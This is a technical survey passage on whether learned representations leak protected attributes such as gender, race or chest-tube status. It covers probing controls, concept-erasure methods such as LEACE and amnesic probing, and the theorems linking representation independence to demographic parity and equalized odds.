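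Selectivity can reverse a comparison between layers. Linear probes were more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 versus 96.6 percent), but less selective (26.0 versus 31.4). The first layer's higher accuracy may only mean that it makes individual words easier to identify. In an audit, the layer to attack is the one that matters in use, which is the head's input if the concern is what the head might exploit, or the shared vector if the concern is what a recipient might infer.

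Pimentel and colleagues reject the distinction behind control tasks. In their view, if a probe can learn the task from the vectors, the vectors contain the information. This is surely right for privacy, since a patient is no better protected if the attacker had to memorise a lot. Ease of extraction matters more for predicting whether a future head will pick up an attribute. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) measures this ease as the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the vectors. Fewer bits are needed when a probe can learn the labels from few examples.

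In a leakage test split by person, memorising random labels does not help the attacker, because the people in the test set are new. Shuffled labels are still useful for measuring noise. He and colleagues shuffled the chest-tube labels among patients with the same diagnosis and retrained the attacker 20 times. They used the spread of these scores to set a threshold of 0.5785, so an AUROC of 0.57 on those data would not count as evidence of leakage. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a similar control for vectors from a language model's chain of reasoning, shuffling labels among vectors at the same position because position alone helps to predict the label.

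### What a high score does not establish

A successful attack shows that someone can infer S from H, but not which features the attack relied on. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that an attacker may rely on features of the task even when features of the protected attribute would be enough for perfect accuracy.

A small example shows why. Suppose each vector has a gender coordinate and an occupation coordinate:

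| | Gender coordinate | Occupation coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Female nurse | 1 | 1 |
| Male surgeon | −1 | −1 |
| Female surgeon | 3 | −1 |
| Male nurse | −3 | 1 |

The gender coordinate alone separates women from men, with the closest points at a distance of 1 from the boundary. The sum of the gender and occupation coordinates also separates them, with every point at a distance of 1.41. Many training methods favour the wider margin, so they produce an attacker that relies partly on occupation.

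Two representations can give an attacker the same accuracy for different reasons. Kumar and colleagues tried to remove traces of negation words from a classifier that detects contradictions between sentences, built on RoBERTa, a transformer similar to BERT. After adversarial training, the attacker's accuracy stopped falling at a level determined by how often negation and contradiction occurred together. A representation with no trace of negation could produce that accuracy, because the attacker could still infer negation from contradiction, but so could a representation that kept some trace. The classifier's errors showed that it still relied on negation.

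They suggest testing reliance directly, on the examples that break the usual association:

spuriousness = |1 − (accuracy on those examples ÷ accuracy of a clean classifier on them)|

The clean classifier trains on examples with only one value of S, so it cannot learn S as a shortcut. In the skewed tweets, the examples that break the association are sad tweets in African-American English and happy tweets in Standard American English. If a classifier gets 60 percent of these right and the clean classifier gets 75 percent, the score is 0.2. The score measures the classifier's behaviour, so it complements an attack on the vectors but cannot replace it.

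### Plots that look mixed

Some papers use plots as evidence that an attribute has been removed. In *fairBERTs*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) altered BERT's vectors to hide gender and plotted them with t-SNE, a method that draws vectors as points on a plane while trying to keep close neighbours together. The vectors for men and women formed separate clusters before the change and were mixed together after it. Li and colleagues concluded that gender could no longer be inferred from the vectors, but they did not train a new attacker to check.

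A plot of representations can show the genders mixed together even when an attacker can recover gender perfectly. For example, suppose each person is represented by 768 numbers, of which 767 vary independently of gender with a variance of 1, and the last is 1 for women and −1 for men. The squared distance between two people of the same gender averages 1,534, with a standard deviation of about 78, and a difference in gender adds only 4. Near neighbours are therefore almost as likely to be of different genders as of the same one, so a plot based on neighbours will mix the genders, even though a linear attacker can identify everyone's gender from the last number.

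### Imputation and conditional leakage

When Y and S are associated, a leakage figure can be misleading even with a strong attacker and a proper baseline. For example, a vector that reveals only that someone is a nurse makes it more likely that the person is a woman. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (November 2026), He and colleagues use the term imputation for this inference about S from the true label alone. Conditional leakage is the additional information about S that the vector gives someone who already knows the label. A custodian who shares vectors so that others can predict Y cannot prevent imputation without spoiling the task, but might hope to prevent conditional leakage.

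For a yes-or-no label and two groups, they measure the association as:

β = P(Y = 1 | S = 1) − P(Y = 1 | S = 0)

In their hospital data, Y is pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) and S is the presence of a chest tube. Pneumothorax appears in 88 percent of the images with a tube and 11 percent of those without, so β is 0.77. The best AUROC that anyone can reach from the label alone is the imputation ceiling:

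ceiling = 1/2 + |β|/2

The formula follows from comparing a random patient who has a tube with one who does not. The diagnosis ranks them correctly if only the patient with the tube has a collapsed lung, which happens 78.4 percent of the time. They tie if they have the same diagnosis, which happens 20.2 percent of the time and counts half. The total is 0.886.

He and colleagues proved that if H reveals nothing about S beyond what Y reveals, no attack on H can exceed this ceiling. An attack that exceeds it therefore demonstrates conditional leakage, but one that scores below it does not rule such leakage out, because erasure may have obscured the diagnosis while leaving other signs of the tube in place.

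Conditional AUROC measures the second quantity directly. The attacker receives the true label along with the vector, and the evaluator compares only patients who have the same label:

conditional AUROC = v₀ × AUROC among Y = 0 + v₁ × AUROC among Y = 1

The weights v₀ and v₁ add up to 1. Each is proportional to the number of pairs in its diagnosis group, where a pair is one patient with the attribute and one without. An attacker that uses only the diagnosis gives both patients in a pair the same value, so it scores exactly 0.5.

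### Chest X-rays that passed two audits

He and colleagues used RAD-DINO, an encoder trained on chest X-rays, to compute vectors for 19,237 X-rays from a hospital in Dunedin, New Zealand. Experts had marked the chest tubes in these images by hand. The researchers applied LEACE to remove information about chest tubes from the vectors, then ran two common audits.

One audit trains a linear attacker and checks that it performs at chance. The attacker scored exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit LEACE, but LEACE guarantees that score, so it is not evidence about new patients. The other audit compares an attack on the vectors with what the label alone reveals. The best attacker scored 0.804, below the label's ceiling of 0.886, which would suggest that the vectors revealed nothing beyond the diagnosis.

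But an attacker that was also given the diagnosis reached a conditional AUROC of 0.771 (95 percent interval 0.744 to 0.797), which showed a leak that both audits had missed.

Simple numbers show how this can happen. Suppose 80 percent of patients with a tube have a collapsed lung, against 20 percent of those without, and LEACE leaves one useful coordinate:

| | With a tube | Without a tube |
|---|---|---|
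| Collapsed lung | 2 (80% of them) | 5 (20% of them) |
| No collapsed lung | −3 (20% of them) | 0 (80% of them) |
| Average | 1 | 1 |

The two averages match, so the coordinate passes the linear test. But among patients with a collapsed lung, a value of 2 means the patient has a tube and a value of 5 means the patient doesn't.

Giving everyone with a collapsed lung a 5 and everyone else a 0 would end this leak, but the group averages would become 4 and 1. He and colleagues proved that whenever Y and S are associated, a representation can have equal group averages both overall and within each diagnosis only if its average does not differ between diagnoses. This is a linear version of the conflict between demographic parity and equalized odds.

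The example also shows why erasure harms the task. A patient with a collapsed lung and a tube scores 2, only slightly more than a healthy patient without a tube, who scores 0. In the real data, LEACE lowered a linear classifier's AUROC for pneumothorax from 0.907 to 0.731. Comparisons between patients with and without tubes accounted for 73 percent of the drop.

Some of the leakage that a linear attacker found could have come from applying LEACE to patients it had not been fitted on. In a follow-up analysis, the researchers fitted LEACE on the same vectors they released. A linear attacker that knew the diagnosis still scored 0.564 among patients without pneumothorax and 0.530 among those with it. The researchers also tested an older protection method, which subtracts the average difference between patients with and without tubes. It raised a neural network's conditional AUROC from 0.877 to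 0.944, so the network could infer patients' treatment history more accurately.

### Erasing within each diagnosis

Task-conditional LEACE, an alternative from He and colleagues, targets the differences that remain among patients with the same diagnosis. It uses the LEACE formula but removes up to two directions, one for the covariance between the vector and S among patients with pneumothorax and one for the same covariance among the rest. Fitting it requires labels for both Y and S, but the same fitted formula then applies to every new vector without either label.

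| | Original vectors | LEACE | Task-conditional LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on the vector alone | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Conditional AUROC | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Pneumothorax, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

The new method cut the linear classifier's loss from 0.176 to 0.042. It left about as much conditional leakage as LEACE, so it makes the vector more useful but not more private. The benefit is smaller if the recipient uses a small neural network, which loses only 0.021 with LEACE and 0.015 with the new method.

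An audit that attacked only the vector would rank task-conditional LEACE as the leakier of the two methods, at 0.857 against 0.804. He and colleagues consider this ranking a mistake, because the difference reflects what can already be inferred from the diagnosis. Their view is reasonable when recipients are entitled to the diagnosis. If the vectors reach someone who is not, task-conditional LEACE leaves a patient's treatment history more exposed, however the attacker infers it.

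### Eighty-five pairs of facial attributes

To test whether the findings held more widely, He and colleagues used CelebA and four general-purpose vision encoders. They chose 100 pairs of attributes in advance, with one attribute in each pair as the task and the other as S. Of these, 85 pairs had enough images in every combination. The association |β| ranged from 0 to 0.684. They held back 80 percent of the celebrities until the main experiment.

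After LEACE, conditional AUROC averaged between 0.860 and 0.900, depending on the encoder, and at least 91.5 percent of the original conditional leakage remained. Conditioning on the label made little difference here. An attack on the vector alone scored about 0.003 higher on average, and 0.008 to 0.010 higher for the third of pairs with the strongest associations. Any evaluator using a nonlinear attacker would have found most of this leakage, even without conditioning on the label. The conditional test matters most when the task and the attribute are closely linked, as collapsed lungs and chest tubes are.

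The researchers had predicted that task-conditional LEACE would reduce the linear classifier's loss in comparisons between people with and without S. Averaged over all 85 pairs, this loss fell from 0.011–0.014 to 0.004–0.007. But after correction for the 12 tests they had planned on these data, the p-values were 0.056 to 0.109, so the prediction failed by their own standard. The improvement came almost entirely from the strongly associated pairs, where task-conditional LEACE removed about two thirds of the loss. For the weakest associations, it did slightly worse than LEACE.

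The argument therefore depends heavily on the medical result, which comes from one pair of attributes at one hospital. The team had explored those X-rays before fixing its plan, unlike the sealed part of CelebA. Each test set had only 34 images of tubes without pneumothorax, yet comparisons involving those images make up just over half the weight in the conditional AUROC. Two other encoders scored lower, at 0.671 and 0.648. Those scores may be underestimates, because the validation sets had too few such images to select attackers by their conditional score, and the neural network alone reached 0.723 and 0.731.

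## Why can representations leak when predictions look fair?

A prediction head usually depends on only a small part of the vector it receives. The rest of the vector can contain information about the protected attribute S without affecting any prediction.

A linear head for a yes-or-no decision multiplies the vector h by a list of weights w, adds a constant and accepts the person if the total is positive. Any change to h at right angles to w leaves the total the same. If h has 768 numbers, 767 independent directions have no effect on the decision. A linear head for the 28 occupations in Bias in Bios picks the occupation with the highest score. Its choice depends on at most 27 directions, so at least 741 have no effect.

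*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes these ignored directions as the null space of a layer's weights W. The null space contains every vector v for which Wv = 0, so adding v to a representation h changes nothing in the layer's product, W(h + v) = Wh. The paper extends the idea to several layers together, where it includes any change that leaves the final output the same.

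### A vector with two numbers

In the smallest example, the representation is two numbers, H = (T, S). T is 1 for qualified people and −1 for everyone else, and S is 1 for group A and −1 for group B. Each group has 100 members, half of them qualified, so T is independent of S. The head has weights (1, 0), so its score is T. It accepts the 50 qualified people in each group and nobody else, which satisfies both demographic parity and equalized odds. But an attacker with access to H can still read everyone's group from S.

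Suppose another team reuses the same vectors to predict a new label, which agrees with S for 80 percent of people and is unrelated to T. The label is positive for 80 people in group A and 20 in group B. A head that used T would be right half the time, so ordinary training will settle on weights like (0, 1).

| | Original task, weights (1, 0) | New task, weights (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 100% | 80% |
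| Accepted in group A | 50 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Accepted in group B | 50 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Attacker's accuracy on H | 100% | 100% |

The new head wrongly accepts 20 people in group A and wrongly rejects 20 in group B. The groups' base rates differ by 60 points, but their acceptance rates differ by 100, although the encoder and its vectors have not changed. Deleting S from the vectors before sharing them would have prevented this, but it would also have left the second team with nothing that predicts its label.

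### Fair predictions from an unchanged vector

Real systems can make fair predictions from a leaky H for several other reasons. The simplest is that the designer froze the encoder and trained only the head, which leaves H unchanged.

Du, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021) did this deliberately in *Fairness via Representation Neutralization*. They trained a classifier in the usual way, froze its encoder and retrained the head on averages of the vectors of two people with the same label but from different groups. In the two-number example, a qualified person from group A has the vector (1, 1) and one from group B has (1, −1), so their average is (1, 0). The group number is always zero in these averages, so the head cannot learn to associate it with the label. They also penalized the head for changing its prediction as the mixture moves from an even average towards either person, which pushes the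 weight on the group number towards zero.

Du and colleagues reported less discrimination on tabular and image data, with little loss of performance. When the model is in use, however, the head receives ordinary vectors again, and an attacker would too. Mao, Deng and colleagues (2023) likewise found in *Last-Layer Fairness Fine-tuning is Simple and Effective for Neural Networks* that retraining only the last layer could make predictions fairer.

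Training the encoder too doesn't necessarily remove S. *FairSplit* (Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues, 2026) sorts the encoder's dimensions into a "Fair Space", which the head receives, and a "Sensitive Space", which it does not. Training lowers the dependence on S in the Fair Space and raises it in the Sensitive Space. The encoder's full vector therefore reveals S by design, and an organisation that stored or shared that vector would expose S even if the classifier's decisions were fair.

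Thresholds can also hide gender information contained in the scores. Suppose qualified women score 0.9 and qualified men 0.7, while unqualified women score 0.1 and unqualified men 0.3. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier makes no mistakes and its decisions show no gap between equally qualified women and men, even though each person's score reveals their gender.

Some methods produce fair predictions because they use S. Suppose a test gives everyone in group B 2 points too few, so that qualified people score 1 in group A and −1 in group B, and unqualified people score −1 and −3. No single threshold works, because qualified members of group B have the same score as unqualified members of group A. A head with access to the group can add 2 points for members of group B and classify everyone correctly. Gate can make this kind of correction because it feeds the group into H, and erasing S would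 bring the errors back.

### Encoding is different from use

*Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) treats a model as encoding group membership if the group can be decoded from the representation with better than chance accuracy. A head uses group membership if changing the information about it in the representation would change the head's output.

For a linear head, one simple measure of the connection is:

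difference in average score = w · (μ_A − μ_B)

Here μ_A and μ_B are the two groups' average vectors. In the two-number example they are (0, 1) and (0, −1), so they differ by (0, 2). The groups' average scores differ by 0 with the original weights (1, 0) and by 2 with the new weights (0, 1). The head's weights are trained to predict Y, but an attacker can choose whatever weights best separate the groups.

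Two random directions in 768 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine typically around 0.04, so a head is unlikely to align closely with the group difference by chance. Training can align them, however, if the group helps predict the label. A zero result from the formula doesn't prove fairness, because groups with the same average score can still have different acceptance rates.

A high attacker score therefore shows that the vector encodes the protected attribute, but not that the model uses it. To test whether the model uses it, researchers have to intervene on the vector and see whether the output changes.

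### Removing a property from BERT

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, introduced a test of this kind. They used the linear erasure method INLP to remove a grammatical property from BERT's vectors. They then passed the edited vectors to BERT's word-prediction layer, without retraining it, and measured how many words it still predicted correctly.

Any edit might damage the vectors, so one control removed the same number of random directions for comparison. A second control gave the model the correct value of the erased property and retrained the prediction layer. If accuracy recovered, the loss of that property could explain the drop in accuracy.

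Before any removal, the layer predicted about 94 percent of words correctly. This is high because the words were visible in the input.

| Property | Linear classifier's accuracy (most common label) | Words correct after removing the property | Words correct after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92.3% (31.8%) | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% (86.1%) | 83.1% | 92.6% |
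| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% (58.5%) | 94.3% | 93.9% |

BERT's vectors encoded where phrases start and end, but removing that information did not make its predictions worse. Across six properties, Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between how well a classifier could recover a property and how much removing it mattered. Six properties are few for measuring a correlation, so the phrase-boundary result is better evidence. That result depends on the task, though. When BERT had to guess hidden words, removing the boundary information lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 percentage points, slightly more than random removal did.

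The main weakness of the original test was INLP. To erase the type of grammatical link between words, it removed 738 of the 768 dimensions, and removing 738 random dimensions was almost as destructive. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) sets out two criteria for such edits. An edit is complete if it fully transforms the target property, and selective if it leaves other properties alone. INLP often does badly on selectivity.

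In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated three of the experiments. With INLP, random removal did more damage than targeted removal for two of the three properties, so those tests gave no evidence that BERT uses those two properties. LEACE, which needs to remove far fewer directions, gave a clearer result. Erasing a detailed set of 45 parts of speech lowered word accuracy from 94.1 to 71.0 percent, while removing 45 random directions left it at 94.0. BERT therefore uses parts of speech, but the 82-point fall in the original experiment greatly overstated how much.

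### Patient characteristics in chest X-rays

Kim and colleagues ran a similar test on chest X-rays, covering 24 attributes and 230,697 images from 60,518 patients. Removing sex or race hardly affected how well a linear head detected findings.

Encoding alone is a poor guide to fairness. The vectors encoded age strongly, and removing it lowered the average AUROC by 0.012, while removing sex lowered it by less than 0.001. Age is informative about the findings because enlarged hearts and fluid in the lungs, both visible on an X-ray, become more common with age. Sex is only weakly associated with most of the findings.

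Unlike in amnesic probing, Kim and colleagues retrained the head after removing each attribute. A head that had relied on race could have switched to other features with little loss of accuracy. The results therefore show how little a linear head needs race, but they don't measure how much a particular head used it. A change in AUROC also doesn't measure how many patients' results would change.

The removal was also linear, and a small neural network could still recover sex with an AUROC of 0.97 and race with 0.91 afterwards. A nonlinear head might therefore have used information that the linear one could not. Kim and colleagues checked five attributes with a nonlinear erasure method and found the same ranking, with sex and race at the bottom, so the ranking is less likely to be an artefact of linear removal. But the encoders were frozen throughout, and fine-tuning could change how a model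 uses these attributes.

These classifiers were unfair. Across nine encoders, AUROC was on average 0.069 higher for the best-served of four racial groups than for the worst-served. For the six encoders in the main test, removing race reduced the gap only from 0.071 to 0.070, while removing heart failure and atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, widened it to 0.079. Kim and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to differences between groups in how common the findings are and how they appear on X-rays, and partly to chance in the smaller groups. A classifier can therefore encode race, make little linear use of it, and still perform unequally across racial groups.

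Yang and colleagues thought the chest X-ray model CheXzero might have gaps between groups because it encodes demographics. They trained a linear classifier on its vectors for 480 X-rays, and the classifier recognised patients' demographics better than three experienced radiologists did. But when Kim and colleagues put a linear head on CheXzero's vectors, removing race lowered AUROC by only 0.0013, while the racial gap was 0.059. This result weakens the explanation but does not rule it out, because predictions could still depend on race nonlinearly and Yang and colleagues did not test the same head.

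A smaller check on another dataset, CheXpert Plus, also found a persistent racial gap and almost no effect from removing race. The dataset lacked the diagnosis records needed to test whether an attribute's association with a finding predicts its use elsewhere.

### Amplifying a difference between names

Removing information tests whether a model needs it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for studying neural networks, contrasts this with activation patching, which inserts part of one input's representation into another's to test whether the information is enough to change the output.

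Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, studied mortgage decisions with a related method called steering. They used decoder language models, which generate text, so the results may not carry over to an encoder with a small head. They wrote 1,500 pairs of invented applications. Each pair had the same income, credit score, loan and county, but one application had a name associated with Black Americans and the other a name associated with white Americans. They had Gemma 3, a 12-billion-parameter Google model, approve or deny each application with a single letter.

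The model approved 27.27 percent of applications with white-associated names and 27.13 percent of those with Black-associated names. The decision differed in only 22 pairs, 12 of which favoured the white-associated name. This is strong evidence of equal treatment by name on these applications. The experiment could not test equalized odds because the applicants were invented and had no repayment outcomes.

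Tripathy and Buckmann then compared the vectors at the last token, where the model produces its answer. For each pair of names, they subtracted the vector for the white-associated name from the vector for the Black-associated name, then averaged the results. The length of this average difference grew from almost 0 in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then fell to about 8 in the last. The vectors themselves also got longer, and the difference was about 1 percent of the length of a typical vector at both layer 24 and layer 46. They didn't train an attacker, so they showed that the groups differ on average but not how accurately someone could infer the group from a single vector.

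To see whether this difference could affect decisions, they added a multiple of it to the vector in one layer and let the later layers continue as usual:

new h = h + α × (average difference)

They tried values of α from 5 to 40 on 100 pairs. The model had originally approved 32 of the applications with white-associated names. At α = 40, adding the difference in layers 18 to 24 turned almost all of these approvals into denials. Subtracting it for denied applications with Black-associated names produced few approvals.

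They conclude that the hidden information is relevant to the decision, but the size of the intervention limits that conclusion. Actually changing the name moves the vector by one average difference (α = 1), and this altered the decision in only 22 of 1,500 pairs. At α = 40, the added vector is about 40 percent as large as the original one. The flips show that later layers respond to a greatly amplified version of the difference, but not that they respond to it at its normal size.

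An oversized intervention can also change the output by a route that the model never uses on real inputs. Grant and colleagues built a small network in which this happens even at α = 1. One of its internal units adds the first two numbers of the vector, subtracts the other two and passes on the result only if it is positive:

| | Vector | Unit's output |
|---|---|---|
| Class A | (1, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 |
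| Class B | (0, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 |
| First class B vector plus the average difference | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0.5 |

The unit is inactive for every natural input. Adding the average difference between the classes activates it, and it alone changes the decision from B to A. Someone who saw only the changed decision might conclude that the intervention had shown how the network normally recognises class A.

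Tripathy and Buckmann included a control that addresses part of this concern. They computed average differences between names associated with the same race, and adding these flipped far fewer decisions. But these differences were much shorter than the racial difference, so multiplying them by the same α disturbed the vectors less. Random vectors of the same length as the racial difference would have been a better control, similar to the random directions in amnesic probing.

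The same problem affects their test of the late layers, where steering had little effect. They added the difference from layer 46 at layer 24, where it flipped every approval at α = 10. They interpret this as evidence that the late-layer difference is a meaningful signal and not accumulated noise. But that difference is longer than layer 24's own, and they describe no rescaling, so its length may account for some of the effect.

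The one-way pattern is also hard to interpret. Gemma denied nearly three quarters of all applications, so if a large disturbance tends to produce a denial, approvals would flip more easily than denials whatever the vector represented. In Qwen2.5, steering was most effective on applications with Black-associated names, the reverse of Gemma. In Llama 3.1, steering made the answers incoherent before it produced reliable flips. Without steering, all three models treated the names about equally, while the internal difference grew across the layers. These findings are better supported than the claim that the difference is relevant to decisions, which would need flips at α near 1 or a control of equal length.

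## Does removing the protected attribute make predictions fair?

Removing the protected attribute from a representation guarantees demographic parity for every head that uses the representation, but it does not guarantee equalized odds. When base rates differ between groups, no useful binary classifier that uses the representation can satisfy equalized odds.

### Why independence gives demographic parity

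Suppose H is exactly independent of S and the head receives nothing except H. The head accepts people whose vectors fall in some set R and rejects everyone else. For each group s:

P(Ŷ = 1 | S = s) = P(H ∈ R | S = s) = P(H ∈ R)

The first step holds because the vector alone determines the prediction, and the second because H is independent of S. The result does not depend on s, so the head accepts every group at the same rate. Since R can be any set, the proof covers nonlinear heads, heads for future tasks, and heads designed to discriminate against a group. The proof fails if the head also receives S or applies a different threshold to each group.

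Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues point out in *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?* (2023) that the same argument works among people with the same true label. If H is independent of S within each label (H ⊥ S given Y), every head satisfies equalized odds. Below, "full removal" means aiming for H ⊥ S, and "conditional removal" means aiming for H ⊥ S given Y.

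### When some leakage remains

Real encoders come close to independence at best. Let B be the balanced accuracy of the best possible attacker. Anyone can turn a yes-or-no head into an attacker by guessing "woman" when it accepts a person and "man" when it rejects one. If the head accepts a share a of the women and a share b of the men, this attack has a balanced accuracy of:

½a + ½(1 − b) = ½(1 + a − b)

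No attacker does better than B, so a − b is at most 2B − 1. Swapping the guesses gives the same limit when the head favours men:

parity gap of any head ≤ 2B − 1

McNamara and colleagues proved this bound, which they state in terms of error rates, and showed that it is the tightest possible. A classifier could use the best attacker's guesses as its decisions, and its parity gap would then be exactly 2B − 1.

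The gap can be at most 0.10 when B is 0.55 and at most 0.80 when B is 0.90. Attackers recover gender almost perfectly from BERT's unedited vectors for Bias in Bios, so the bound there is close to 1. The bound is useful only when attackers do little better than chance. A high bound doesn't mean the predictions are unfair, because the head may not use the group information.

Measured attackers do not give this guarantee, because the bound needs an upper limit on B and an attacker's score is only a lower limit. Elazar and Goldberg's fresh attacker scored 56 percent, which meant that at least one head would have had a parity gap of 12 points, even though their adversary's score of 49 percent might have suggested that no head could produce a noticeable gap.

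A few methods can calculate a ceiling on balanced accuracy because they model each group's distribution of vectors explicitly, though the ceiling is only as reliable as that model. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* used one of them, fair normalizing flows, on Adult, a dataset of census records for predicting income. The ceiling was 0.55, which limits the parity gap to 0.10, and the measured gap was 0.04.

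Two groups' selection rates can have a small gap but a ratio far from 1. Suppose 2 percent of men have a vector that no woman has, and the two groups' vectors are otherwise indistinguishable. Then B is 0.51 and no head can have a gap above 2 percentage points. But a head that selects only people with that vector selects no women, so its selection ratio is zero. McNamara and colleagues therefore bound the ratio separately, using the single most revealing vector rather than average leakage.

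### Why equalized odds does not follow

If a yes-or-no classifier satisfies equalized odds, its parity gap equals the difference in base rates times the difference between its true and false positive rates, as it did for the classifier that accepted 52 percent of one group and 31 percent of the other. Demographic parity requires this gap to be zero, so if the base rates differ, the true and false positive rates must be equal. The classifier then accepts unqualified people as often as qualified ones. No useful classifier meets this condition, although tossing a coin or accepting everybody does.

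Suppose 60 of 100 women and 30 of 100 men are qualified. A tool has to accept 45 women and 45 men to satisfy parity, and it chooses qualified people first.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified people accepted | 45 of 60 (75%) | 30 of 30 (100%) |
| Unqualified people accepted | 0 of 40 (0%) | 15 of 70 (21%) |

The head rejects one in four qualified women and no qualified men. Any useful head on a gender-independent representation must produce some disparity of this kind.

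Risk scores have a similar problem. Scores are calibrated if, for example, 70 percent of the people with a score of 0.7 turn out positive. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) shows that calibrated scores must have different averages for groups with different base rates, because each group's average score equals its base rate.

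With more than two labels, a partly useful classifier can avoid the conflict. Suppose half the women and half the men in a dataset are professors, and the rest are nurses and surgeons in proportions that differ by gender. A classifier that recognises every professor and labels everyone else "surgeon" predicts each occupation at the same rate for both genders, overall and within each true occupation. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* states that the conflict extends to several labels whenever base rates differ, but this example shows that the claim is too strong. The exception is limited, though, because this classifier cannot tell nurses from surgeons.

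### The cost in errors

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved that under demographic parity, the two groups' error rates add up to at least the difference between their base rates. Each wrong decision moves the number of people accepted at most one away from the number qualified. A group's error rate is therefore at least the distance between its acceptance rate and its base rate. If both groups have the acceptance rate r, and the base rates are 0.6 and 0.3:

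sum of error rates ≥ |0.6 − r| + |r − 0.3| ≥ 0.3

The tool in the table reaches this minimum, with 15 errors in each group of 100. A tool that accepted 60 people from each group could also reach it, but all 30 errors would be about men. At least one group always has an error rate of 0.15 or more. The theorem adds the two error rates without weighting them by group size, so overall accuracy can still be high if the group with the higher error rate is small.

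The limit is lower when some leakage remains. Zhao and Gordon's version for imperfect removal takes the difference in base rates and subtracts the distance between the groups' distributions of H, which equals 2B − 1. With base rates of 0.6 and 0.3 and B at 0.55, the groups' error rates must sum to at least 0.20 instead of 0.30.

They also trained networks on Adult, where 31.0 percent of men and 11.3 percent of women earn at least $50,000. Adversarial training reduced the parity gap from 0.189 to 0.032 and raised the overall error rate from 15.7 to 16.6 percent. Making the adversary's weight ten times higher raised the error rate to 20.1 percent but reduced the gap only to 0.028. Most of the improvement in parity therefore came with only a small increase in errors. The theorem doesn't explain the larger increase with the strongest adversary, because the summed error rates were well above the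 theorem's minimum throughout, at 0.275 before debiasing and 0.360 with that adversary.

Zhao and Gordon also show that removing S helps to equalize the groups' overall error rates if the labels are nearly noiseless and the same decision rule is right for both groups. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) recommends equal error rates as an alternative to demographic parity, because a perfect classifier has equal error rates whatever the groups' base rates. On Adult, however, the strongest adversary only reduced the difference between men's and women's error rates from 0.115 to 0.112.

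### New populations and new tasks

H and S can be independent in one population but not in another. Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021) proved in *Impossibility results for fair representations* that no representation can guarantee demographic parity in every population unless it gives everyone the same vector.

Their proof starts with any head that accepts some people and rejects others. There must be either a type of woman it accepts and a type of man it rejects, or the reverse. In a population of only those two types, the head accepts everyone in one group and nobody in the other. Real populations are less extreme, but they vary. Lechner and colleagues give the example of loans, where the mix of applicants changes between branches, loan sizes and dates. A designer who removes S using national data cannot guarantee parity at each branch.

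Their second result keeps the population fixed and considers two tasks, with labels Y₁ and Y₂. If base rates differ for at least one task, no representation can both allow perfect predictions of the two labels and guarantee that every head satisfies equalized odds on both tasks. A head that predicts Y₁ perfectly could also be used to predict Y₂, so the guarantee has to cover that use.

To see why this is impossible, count the people in each group who have each combination of labels:

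| | Y₂ positive | Y₂ negative |
|---|---|---|
| Y₁ positive | n₁₁ | n₁₀ |
| Y₁ negative | n₀₁ | n₀₀ |

If Y₁ is the decision and Y₂ the true label, equalized odds requires n₁₁/n₀₁ and n₁₀/n₀₀ to be the same for women and men. If the roles are reversed, n₁₁/n₁₀ and n₀₁/n₀₀ must also be the same for both groups. Together, these ratios determine what fraction of each group falls in each of the four cells, so women and men must have equal base rates for both labels. The argument assumes that every combination of labels occurs. It fails, for example, if Y₂ is always the opposite of Y₁, but such a pair is really one task.

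These theorems weaken the hope of Zemel and colleagues that a custodian could clean a representation once and make every later classifier fair. Lechner and colleagues explain that earlier methods succeeded because their designers had data from the population on which they measured fairness and, for equalized odds, task labels. But the theorems are about guarantees that hold for every possible classifier, including a malicious one. A particular classifier can still be fair. For example, a recipient who predicts Y₁ perfectly and uses the prediction only for Y₁ satisfies equalized odds.

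### Linear erasure and heads with several classes

Linear erasure is a weaker condition than independence, so it guarantees less about predictions. Ravfogel and colleagues proved a counterpart of the 2B − 1 bound for linear heads with two classes. If the two groups are the same size and no linear attacker exceeds 50 percent accuracy by more than ε, no such head has a parity gap above 2ε. As before, this holds because the head could itself be used as a linear attacker.

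This result limits the attacker's accuracy, whereas LEACE limits only how much an attacker can reduce its loss. The difference can be large. In the earlier example of a linearly guarded coordinate, every man has 0 and 90 percent of women have −1, so a linear head that accepts everyone above −0.5 accepts all the men but only 10 percent of the women. Ordinary training would produce that threshold only if it helped predict the label.

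Classification heads with more than two classes can leak the attribute even if no linear attacker can predict it better than chance, because picking the class with the highest score is a nonlinear step. In the four-quadrant example from Ravfogel and colleagues, the predictions reveal everyone's gender, which violates demographic parity completely.

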